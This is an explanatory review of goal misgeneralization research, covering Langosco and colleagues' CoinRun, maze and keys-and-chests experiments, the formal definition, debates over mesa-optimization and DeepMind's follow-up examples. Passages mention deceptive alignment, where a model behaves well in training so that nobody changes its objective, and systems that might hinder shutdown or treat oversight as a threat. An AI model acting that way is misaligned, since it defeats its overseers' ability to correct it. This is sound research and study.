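# How Lauro Langosco's goal misgeneralization experiments influenced AI alignment research

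## What the original experiments found

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. AI alignment researchers had discussed the possibility for years before *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first explicit demonstrations, in a handful of simple video games. An earlier version went online in 2021 under the name "objective robustness failure".

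The experiments used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, to teach programs to play games. The program, called the agent, receives an observation and picks an action. The environment responds with a new observation and sometimes with a number, the reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The part of the agent that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Many methods also train a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation; the policy is then called the actor. During training, an action that turns out better than the critic estimated becomes more likely. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic.

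Agents often fail out-of-distribution, in situations that differ systematically from those of training. Usually they stop doing anything sensible. In the slides for their talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this capability generalization failure with an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still dodges obstacles and navigates competently, but it goes to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish the two failures because, while an incompetent agent can cause accidents, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

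The project began at AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers try safety research in teams. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the camp's summary, lists Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as the team, with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator. Lee Sharkey, whose team was building tools to visualize what neurons in game-playing agents respond to, suggested the suite of games and conceived the best-known experiment. David Krueger joined after the 2021 version of the paper and proposed the formal definition. Laurent Orseau ran the calculation that checks the definition, but too late for the conference's author deadline, so he is listed in later versions of the paper but not in the official ICML record.

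### Four games

All four experiments adapt games from Procgen, OpenAI's suite of arcade-like games in which a program generates every level, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few routes. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used actor-critic method. The researchers then changed one thing about the levels and observed the agents without training them further. The agents behaved consistently across ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

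In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The coin was always at the far right, against the end wall, in the training levels, but at a random reachable spot in the test levels. The agents crossed the test levels competently but generally went past the coin and continued to the right-hand end. Moving right had been a perfect proxy for the intended objective, getting the coin, until the coin was moved.

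Some coins are in the agent's path, so an agent that ignored coins would still pick up a fair number. As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the worst CoinRun agents, which had only seen coins at the end of levels during training, missed the coin less often than this baseline. The usual summary, that the agent ignores the coin, is therefore slightly too strong.

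Later re-runs complicate the point without settling it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. They attribute the small gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. This is plausible, but a comparison with such a clumsy policy cannot separate that skill from a weak tendency to seek the coin. Their baseline also differs from the original one, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Individual runs were less ambiguous. In one, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

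In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two helper policies to decide at each step whether a retrained CoinRun agent should act for itself or hand over to an expert. The helper that saw the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that saw the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), apparently because it was responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which seems hard to reconcile with the invisible-coin baseline. Their evidence is indirect, though, because a helper can fail to use information that is there, and it comes from a different training run.

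In the most encouraging CoinRun result, Langosco and colleagues sharply reduced the failure by training new agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels. They tested fractions up to 20%, and higher fractions reduced the failure further. The ordinary levels varied enough in layout and obstacles to teach robust platform-jumping, but the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so agents could learn to tell the two apart only if the coin's position also varied.

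The first maze experiment, Maze I, repeats the idea with a mouse and a piece of cheese, following an earlier suggestion by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner of a newly generated maze. The mouse still went to that corner in testing, when the cheese could be anywhere.

More varied training helped much more slowly in the maze experiment than in CoinRun. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually widened that region from size 1 to about 16. Performance in fully randomized mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the proxy no longer fitted even the training data perfectly. The difference from CoinRun is probably due to the kind of counterexample. A coin placed at random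 can land at the start of a level, where moving right doesn't lead to it, whereas an agent that heads towards the corner is still rewarded when the cheese is only a few squares away from it.

In Maze II, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location, so position could not help it. The test mazes held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to generalize by colour or by shape. It took the gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line). The 2021 version used a yellow gem in training and then a yellow star and a red gem in testing, and the agent again favoured colour. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

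In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether such agents prefer colour to shape, and found that they mostly do not. They first noticed a flaw in the original set-up. The software shrinks the 512 × 512 image to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. Part of the 89% may therefore come from cases where the red line was missing from the agent's input.

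With cleaned-up objects and a smaller maze, most of 100 retrained agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the line. They attribute this to how screens encode colour. An image reaches the agent as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the red channel gets little signal from a green line and heads for the gem, while one that relies on the green channel tends to take the line. Which channel an agent uses is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. This accounts for much but not all of the variation between agents ($R^2$ of 0.56 in one regression). *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young,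 2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in other mazes with other objects. Maze II still supports the general point that training left the goal ambiguous and something other than the reward resolved the ambiguity.

Keys and Chests, based on a proposal by Matthew Barnett, differs from the other games because the proxy was imperfect even in training. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting all of them made sense. Test levels reversed the ratio. The agents still went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless and the detour only delayed the reward. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display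 in the top-right corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This description is looser than "move right", and they give no rate for the behaviour comparable to the 89% in Maze II. The case is still useful because it shows an agent treating a means to the reward as a goal.

Langosco and his coauthors identify two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, because otherwise the agent memorizes action sequences and fails when the levels change. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training and diverge from it later. Both conditions are easily met in complex environments, but they are not sufficient, because the agent could still learn the intended objective. Which one it learns depends on which is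 easier to learn with the given network and training method. The researchers expect the agent to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features, as a direction does compared with a small yellow disc, or when it can be achieved more often, as collecting keys can compared with opening chests.

### What the actor and the critic learned

The agent's behaviour in CoinRun also fits goals other than "move right". For example, an agent that seeks out a tall, left-facing wall would play the same way. The failure could lie in the critic, which may have taught the actor the wrong goal, or in the actor, which may have failed to learn the right goal from the critic.

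To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

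To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. If the actor had absorbed the critic's preference, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through. Instead, the agent passed through and kept going right every time it reached the wall (n=114), although in a typical run the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to favor being at the wall, but neither had learned to get the coin. The researchers described the actor as having learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

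This is one of the paper's less famous results and arguably one of its more useful. It suggests that fixing the critic would not be enough, since an actor can diverge from a critic that has learned the true value of every situation. However, reaching the coin ended every training episode, so the actor had no experience of the space beyond the wall, and its behaviour there shows only how a learned habit extends to unfamiliar situations. This is still enough to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall".

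### The formal definition

"The agent competently pursues the wrong goal" is a judgement about behaviour. The 2021 version left it informal, but the 2022 paper makes it precise with an idea from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). Any system can be described as a *device*, by the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, by the goal it optimizes. The test is which description predicts its behaviour better. A falling stone is best described as a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path and a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain it. A thermostat is a borderline case, about equally easy to describe either way. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is best described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. This holds even when the network reacts to the board without searching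 ahead, so calling it an agent implies nothing about how it works inside.

Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of what a policy did in an episode. Langosco and colleagues define two probabilities for it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible objectives $R$. Each term is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, weighted by a prior $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, the plausibility of $R$ before seeing any behaviour. The right-hand sum does the same over devices $d$, which are fixed rules that optimize no particular objective. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

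Orseau applied this to a 20 × 20 grid. Each possible objective was to reach a particular accessible square, and all were equally likely in advance. An agent was a policy that usually took a best step towards its square but sometimes erred. A device was a rule that chose a move based on the type of cell just ahead. The trajectories came from scripts rather than trained networks. The script for goal misgeneralization took the shortest path to where the goal used to be, imitating the mouse in Maze I. The script for capability failure moved at random for 50 steps unless it found a memorized route. Lower numbers in the table mean a more probable trajectory.

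| Trajectory | −log p(agent mixture) | −log p(device mixture) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same situation as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing trajectory, the gap is 15.9. Since these are natural logarithms, the agent mixture makes the trajectory about $e^{15.9}$, or eight million, times as probable as the device mixture does. This is because specifying one square out of at most 400 adds at most about 6 units to the negative log probability, and nearly every step after that is predictable, whereas a device that registers only "empty cell ahead" cannot determine where to turn. Neither mixture predicts the stumbling trajectory well. Fifty random choices among four equally likely moves have a negative log probability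 of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$, which is the device mixture's score. The agent mixture scores slightly worse because no goal explains the wandering.

The robust policy is also classified as an agent, as it should be. It differs from the misgeneralizing policy only in its high reward, so the definition of goal misgeneralization has to require low reward as well as agent-like behavior.

The check shows that the definition correctly sorts four clear-cut cases built for the purpose. Langosco and colleagues did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun or the other games, where they instead judged the agents by their low reward and by watching them play. They note that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, and that the sums quickly become intractable in large and complex environments. They also find the split into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made up of several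 agents fits neither description naturally.

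## What the experiments show about inner misalignment

The experiments gave a concrete example of a failure that alignment researchers had described only in theory. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of it to at least 2016 and to an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet it produced humans who mostly care about other things, such as food and love. Many people now cite CoinRun as evidence that the theory was right, but whether it is depends on which part of the theory they mean.

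### The theory before the experiments

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms used to discuss inner misalignment. Training optimizes a network to score well on an objective that the designers chose, called the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting network might also be an optimizer, searching through possible actions and ranking them by an objective that it represents internally. They called this mesa-optimization, and the network's own objective the mesa-objective. They expected it mainly on varied, difficult tasks, where a compact search procedure can replace an enormous list of rules.

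Training rewards a model only for its behaviour, so a wrong mesa-objective can survive as long as it produces good behaviour on the training data. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Hubinger divided the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means matching the training objective to what humans want, and inner alignment, which means matching the model's objective to the training objective. A particularly worrying inner failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model recognises that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody changes its objective.

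Vladimir Mikulik, one of the coauthors, gave a simpler account that doesn't require finding a search process. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps working in new situations. Mikulik split it into the robustness of the system's capabilities and the robustness of its alignment with the base objective. On this account, more robustness is not always better, because a system that stays competent while pursuing the wrong objective could, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either kind of robustness.

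*Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of project ideas, then proposed, among other projects, looking for proxies that a model pursues competently in new situations, partly because a clear demonstration could help persuade people that the problem was real. Matthew Barnett designed the keys-and-chests game in 2019 to imitate evolution. Craving calories was useful to our ancestors because calories were scarce, and the craving remains now that they are plentiful. An agent trained where keys are scarce might likewise go on hoarding them where they are plentiful. Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded agents, one that collected keys and one that opened chests, to see which it resembled.

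In 2020, Hubinger proposed training an agent on mazes where a green arrow marked the end, then testing it on mazes where the arrow was elsewhere. An agent that navigated skilfully to the arrow in testing would have learned the wrong objective, whereas one that got lost would have an ordinary weakness in navigation.

Barnett presented his game as a way to produce a mesa-optimizer. A reader objected that hoarding keys might not prove the agent was one if its policy was too simple. The same objection applies to the experiments Langosco's team later ran.

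### The announcement and its reception

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (Koch and Langosco, 2021) announced the results on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the field's discussion. Koch and Langosco hoped to give machine learning researchers who study out-of-distribution failures an example of inner misalignment as clear as the CoastRunners example of reward misspecification. In that boat-racing game, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points, and the agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Koch and Langosco thought many alignment researchers already found the problem of inner misalignment obvious.

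The replies were warm. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a newsletter on alignment, was glad that someone had finally run the experiments and found the CoinRun experiment especially clear. Neel Nanda liked the videos of agents "doing dumb stuff" and suggested cutting them into five-to-ten-second clips, because the CoastRunners clip had spread thanks to being funny and easy to share.

Jacob Hilton had no doubt that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned the team's analysis of a network's internals. Hilton and others had earlier built tools to show which parts of the screen raised a CoinRun network's estimate of future reward, and the coin appeared to raise it on ordinary levels. When Koch and Langosco applied the tools to levels with moved coins, the effect mostly disappeared. Hilton pointed out that the network came from the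 original version of CoinRun while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so more than the coin's position had changed. The team had also used the test levels to choose which internal features to examine, so it could have missed a coin feature that had only become weaker. Koch and Langosco themselves called part of this analysis inconclusive. The criticism does not affect the evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it shows that establishing what goal a network had learned was much harder than observing what the agent did.

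### Two meanings of "inner misalignment"

Koch and Langosco wrote a companion post on terminology because researchers were using "inner alignment" in two ways. The objective-focused approach, from Hubinger and his coauthors, is about what objective the model has. The designer first specifies an objective that would reward good behaviour in every situation, then makes sure the model adopts it. The generalization-focused approach, which Koch and Langosco took from Shah's talks and comments, is about how the model will behave in new situations. The designer first gets good behaviour in the training situations, then makes sure the model never does anything catastrophic elsewhere.

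The case for focusing on generalization is that training never uses the scores a reward function would give to situations outside the training set, so even a perfect reward function cannot by itself determine what the model does there. The case for focusing on objectives is that if a model plans towards a goal it represents, knowing the goal helps to predict its behaviour in untested situations. Koch and Langosco accepted this but warned that a powerful system might instead run on a complicated mix of heuristics, in which case trying to identify its objective would be of little help in predicting its behaviour. Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused approach, but noted that his preference was not independent evidence for it because the view came largely from him.

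The CoinRun result counts as inner misalignment if the term covers any model whose capabilities carry over to new situations while its apparent objective does not. Armstrong and colleagues use the term this broadly, for a mismatch between the objectives an agent pursues and those it was trained for. Hubinger reserves it for mesa-optimizers and calls the broader failure a lack of objective robustness. The CoinRun agent may not be a mesa-optimizer, because the experiments don't rule out that it crosses levels by habits such as "keep right, and jump at a gap", without representing a destination or comparing plans.

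Langosco and colleagues say that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesaoptimization". They first used the term "objective robustness failure", partly to keep readers from thinking that it did. The later term, "goal misgeneralization", which Shah proposed, does not depend on a notion of optimization either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* still linked to the paper as "previous empirical work demonstrating mesa-optimization".

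How goal misgeneralization relates to mesa-optimization is less settled. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that extended the work, describes mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model runs a search with an explicitly represented objective. It does not require an internal goal for goal misgeneralization in general. By this definition, CoinRun is an example of goal misgeneralization, but it may or may not be an example of mesa-optimization.

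Langosco and colleagues instead treat the two as distinct phenomena that can overlap, which seems more accurate. A mesa-optimizer could have the correct objective and still pursue it in harmful ways, as when a prediction system makes its forecasts come true. It could also deceive people or seek power during training, whereas goal misgeneralization, as they define it, appears only out of distribution. Only a mesa-optimizer whose wrong objective shows up in new situations fits clearly within DeepMind's category.

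The difference affects how much danger we should infer from the games. One commenter on Barnett's proposal saw no reason to care about search in particular, because the argument for risk requires only capabilities that generalize and an objective that doesn't. The commenter is right about the basic argument, and CoinRun supports it. But the more alarming scenarios involve a system that models its overseers and plans around them, and the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right is not evidence of that kind of planning.

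### Objections to the concept

Critics of the distinction between capabilities and goals point out that any failure can look like a wrong goal, since one could say that a robot that falls over wanted to lie on the floor. Koch and Langosco took the problem seriously because Hubinger had defined the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behavior to the reward that the behavior maximizes. If we assume that the agent makes no mistakes, every agent looks perfectly competent, and its "objective" is only its policy written in another form. If we allow for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect strange preferences. One could equally say that the CoinRun agent lacks the capability to go to coins wherever they are.

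Koch and Langosco conceded that no sharp line separates goal failures from capability failures and proposed a spectrum instead. CoinRun lies near the goal end because the agent can still jump and dodge as well as before. A researcher discussing Mikulik's picture described a clear case near the capability end, in which robots plan by searching for actions that score well on a reward function written by their designers. In unfamiliar settings, these robots often score badly on that function because the search becomes too hard. The designers know this is a capability failure because they can read the objective.

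Another reply, at least in principle, comes from the 2022 formal definition, under which a goal as intricate as the policy itself would normally get too little prior weight to explain anything. For CoinRun, the case rests instead on how well a short description predicts the agent's behaviour. "Move right" predicts it well because it fits the agent's run through the permeable end wall. The description of the keys agent is less certain. Adam Shimi, another commenter on the announcement, suggested that the agent might be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests, rather than collecting keys and sometimes visiting chests. The reported behaviour does not clearly distinguish between these two goals.

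Another objection is that an ambiguous training set leaves no fact about which generalization is right. If the coin is always at the right-hand wall, the data support "go right" exactly as well as "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues accept that the data are ambiguous, and write that this makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable in CoinRun and the mazes when the learning algorithm's built-in biases don't match the intended behaviour. They compare it to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer cannot tell which of two rewards an agent is maximizing if the observer only sees it in situations where both rewards call for the same actions.

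The complaint is stronger for Maze II than for CoinRun. CoinRun's reward function rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is, so there is a correct answer even though the training levels did not reveal it. In Maze II, the right choice between the red line and the yellow gem depends only on what the designer intended. In both cases, a correct reward is not enough if the training situations never separate it from its proxies, and designers of complex systems cannot expect to think of every proxy in advance.

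In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares objects to the term "goal misgeneralization". He imagines two AI systems that both seem to make people happy in training. One pursues happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of other drives, such as for energy and memory, that happened to produce helpful behaviour until its circumstances changed. Soares argues that the two need different remedies. Developers would have to correct the first system's concept, whereas they would have to get the second to care about a single concept in the first place. In his view, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper on the risk that future systems will plan towards misaligned internal goals, conflates the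 two under the term "goal misgeneralization".

Soares thought "misgeneralization" was an especially poor word for the system with mixed drives. Primates that invent condoms were never pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they have not generalized one incorrectly. He also feared that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of intelligence, when a system can understand what people mean without caring about it. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging everyone is not the same as making them happy.

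Steven Byrnes replied that Soares was treating generalization as a mental act that the agent performs, well or badly by its own standards. Byrnes used the term neutrally, to mean that an agent gets rewards in some situations and then acts in others. He took the "mis" to refer to what the programmer intended, as when someone says that a program "did the wrong thing". Another commenter thought that "misgeneralization" still suggests there is a natural, correct generalization, and offered "malgeneralization" instead, but worried that people would hear "malicious" in it.

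A member of Langosco's team argued that if the reward is for making people happy and the drugged people count as happy, the system scores well, so its failure is reward misspecification. Only the system with mixed drives would be a case of goal misgeneralization. The team member also admitted that the paper's definition has flaws, because an agent's inner goal may concern things that the game's reward function doesn't cover, and it is "generally sketchy" to apply a reward function beyond the situations used in training.

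Byrnes is right about how the researchers use the term, and his reading suits a result about behaviour. Soares's underlying point still holds, because we cannot tell how to fix an agent just by watching it fail. The CoinRun agent may have a faulty concept of its target or no concept of one. The keys agent looks more like the mixture of drives Soares describes, because its interest in keys and weaker interest in chests worked well together only while keys were scarce.

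### How later writers use the result

CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains CoinRun using Mikulik's two axes, which are whether an agent can avoid obstacles and whether it is trying to get the coin. Of the four combinations, the dangerous one is an agent that avoids obstacles well but does not care about the coin. The chapter introduces the distinction well but simplifies the evidence. CeSIA calls the axes independent, but Koch and Langosco could not separate them cleanly. Given the invisible-coin baseline, the data also do not establish that the agent is completely indifferent to the coin.

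The chapter also suggests that training with randomly placed coins solved the problem. Shimi reads the team's graph as showing that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels cut the failure rate to about a third. That is a large improvement, but it depended on knowing which correlation to break.

The YouTube channel Rational Animations brought the example to a wider audience in a video, which Writer (2025) announced in *Our new video about goal misgeneralization, plus an apology*. The video presents human evolution, a simple AI example and deceptive alignment as related cases. In all three, good behaviour during training leaves open what the system will pursue later. But a deceptive model behaves well in training because it detects that it is being trained. The CoinRun agent did not need to detect this and was not concealing its goal, and moving the coin was enough to reveal the misgeneralization.

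Some recent papers treat the game experiments as stronger evidence. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of AI agents through external rules and sanctions, because they doubt that training alone can keep an agent's goals aligned. They call goal misgeneralization studies the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". They describe the agents' behavior in CoinRun, the cheese maze and Keys and Chests mostly accurately, and they list mesa-optimization as a separate mechanism, but there is a problem with their conclusion.

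The word "spontaneous" fits poorly, because the researchers deliberately built the proxies into the training levels. Shah and colleagues warn that many of their own examples were designed to show the failure and so provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. The same is true of the four games. Pierucci and colleagues also write of internal goals that persist through fine-tuning, but Langosco and colleagues inferred goals from behaviour, considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy existed, and did not test whether further training would remove it.

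In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) cites goal misgeneralization, along with power-seeking and reward tampering, to show that dangerous tendencies are measurable rather than hypothetical. Langosco's experiments support this claim for competent pursuit of an unintended goal. The agents in them also fit Clark's definition of goal-directedness, which requires only that an agent behave approximately as if it were maximizing some objective. However, Clark's main argument concerns agents that can reason about their own goals and see human oversight as a threat to those goals. The CoinRun agents never faced an overseer who could switch them off, and Clark acknowledges that it is still unknown whether today's frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

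## DeepMind's extension and later training experiments

Langosco's team and DeepMind influenced each other. Rohin Shah advised the team during the project, and in 2022 the team adopted his term "goal misgeneralization" to avoid having two names for the same phenomenon and to keep readers from confusing it with a badly specified reward. Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind built on the team's experiments in their own paper, which repeated the CoinRun experiment, added new examples and offered a definition that covers more than game-playing agents.

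### A broader definition

Langosco's team had noted that several goals can fit the same training data. Shah and colleagues start from this ambiguity and point out that it can arise in any system that learns.

They illustrate the point with an imaginary assistant that has no neural network and learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that reproduce Alice's choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, but stops most of all. In both bookings the assistant learns from, she took a non-stop night flight over alternatives that had a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit those bookings equally well, but an assistant that uses them prefers expensive night flights and, from the next list, books the flight Alice would like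 least.

In this definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if developers could tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

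Langosco's formal definition has no such capability requirement, only low reward and agent-like behaviour. Suppose a CoinRun agent can recognize a coin only when there is a wall right behind it. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent runs skilfully to the end of the level. Langosco's definition counts this as goal misgeneralization. DeepMind's definition does so only if the agent could learn to recognize coins in other places with a little more training. If it would have to learn this almost from scratch, the failure is one of capability.

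DeepMind's version is closer to the case that worries alignment researchers, a system that could do what we want but does something else. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to retrain the agent and see how quickly it learns, not just watch it.

The broader scope also has a drawback. Shah and colleagues suggest that a medical image classifier can be seen as an example of goal misgeneralization because it was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Its unintended goal would be to detect rulers. Langosco and colleagues had limited themselves to reinforcement learning partly because capabilities and goals are hard to separate in systems like this one. If the classifier counts as an example, it is hard to say what the new concept adds to the older observation that classifiers rely on misleading cues.

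### DeepMind's examples

The main example came from an earlier DeepMind project on learning by imitation and was not designed to fail. An agent moves through a 3D landscape with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for the correct next sphere, loses reward for a wrong one, and can observe the rewards it has received. Training sometimes included a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order and could drop out partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route.

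The researchers then replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, was penalized repeatedly and scored far worse than a policy that acted at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, which usually does much less harm than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

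It is less clear that the anti-expert case meets DeepMind's own definition. Shah and colleagues list two capabilities for this agent, crossing the landscape and imitating another agent. Neither shows that the agent could, with a little tuning, work out the right order from its penalties.

DeepMind designed Monster Gridworld to produce goal misgeneralization. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable, and then tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, which left this agent in an unfamiliar situation. It kept collecting shields, and over 100 test episodes it gathered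 more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

As in Keys and Chests, the agent kept pursuing something that had been useful only as a means. The failure was partial, because the agent's behaviour lay between the intended goal and always preferring shields. It happened even though the training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since apples had earned reward and shields never had.

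The third example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values and giving the result once all variables were known. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question first. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the result, 8, only after the user answered.

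Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Gopher's behavior can also be described more simply as copying a pattern present in all ten examples. Their definition of goal misgeneralization does not require an internal goal, so it allows both descriptions.

Two further examples are Tree Gridworld and InstructGPT. In Tree Gridworld, an agent that never stops learning gets better at chopping trees until it has cut down nearly all of them. Only much later does it learn to leave enough standing for the forest to regrow. The problem occurs even though there is no separate test phase, so continual training does not by itself remove it. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

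InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization, in which the behaviour would score badly if the training reward were applied in the new situation. OpenAI had told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. The failure would then be specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong and bad behaviour scores well. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been inconsistent, so it was still unclear which kind of failure this was.

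DeepMind's repetition of the CoinRun experiment used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level again ran past it when it was elsewhere. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible, which suggests that they picked up coins only by accident. The original experiment's comparison with invisible coins gave a less clear result, perhaps because the two teams' agents differed.

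When the coin's position varied within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the failure disappeared and agents found coins anywhere. Similarly small shifts had helped much less in Maze I, perhaps because a CoinRun agent can miss the reward by jumping over a coin just short of the wall.

The team designed many of these examples, so they are weak evidence of how common the failure is. A team member later recalled that Monster Gridworld took a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. For instance, the team suspected that a model trained to summarize news might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour looked strange rather than competently directed at a goal.

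In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a summary for general readers, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) asked other researchers to study how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice and to add examples to a public spreadsheet. A spreadsheet of failures cannot show how often they occur. The full paper suggests a better method, in which researchers take features that stay fixed in training, vary them in testing, and count how many lead to goal misgeneralization.

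### Chance and training order

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's colour-versus-shape study of Maze II showed, with over 10 million test episodes, that a single trained network can be unrepresentative of what a training method usually produces. They could run a study this large because their simplified maze cut the time for a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They studied the role of colour channels and also looked for rare behaviour.

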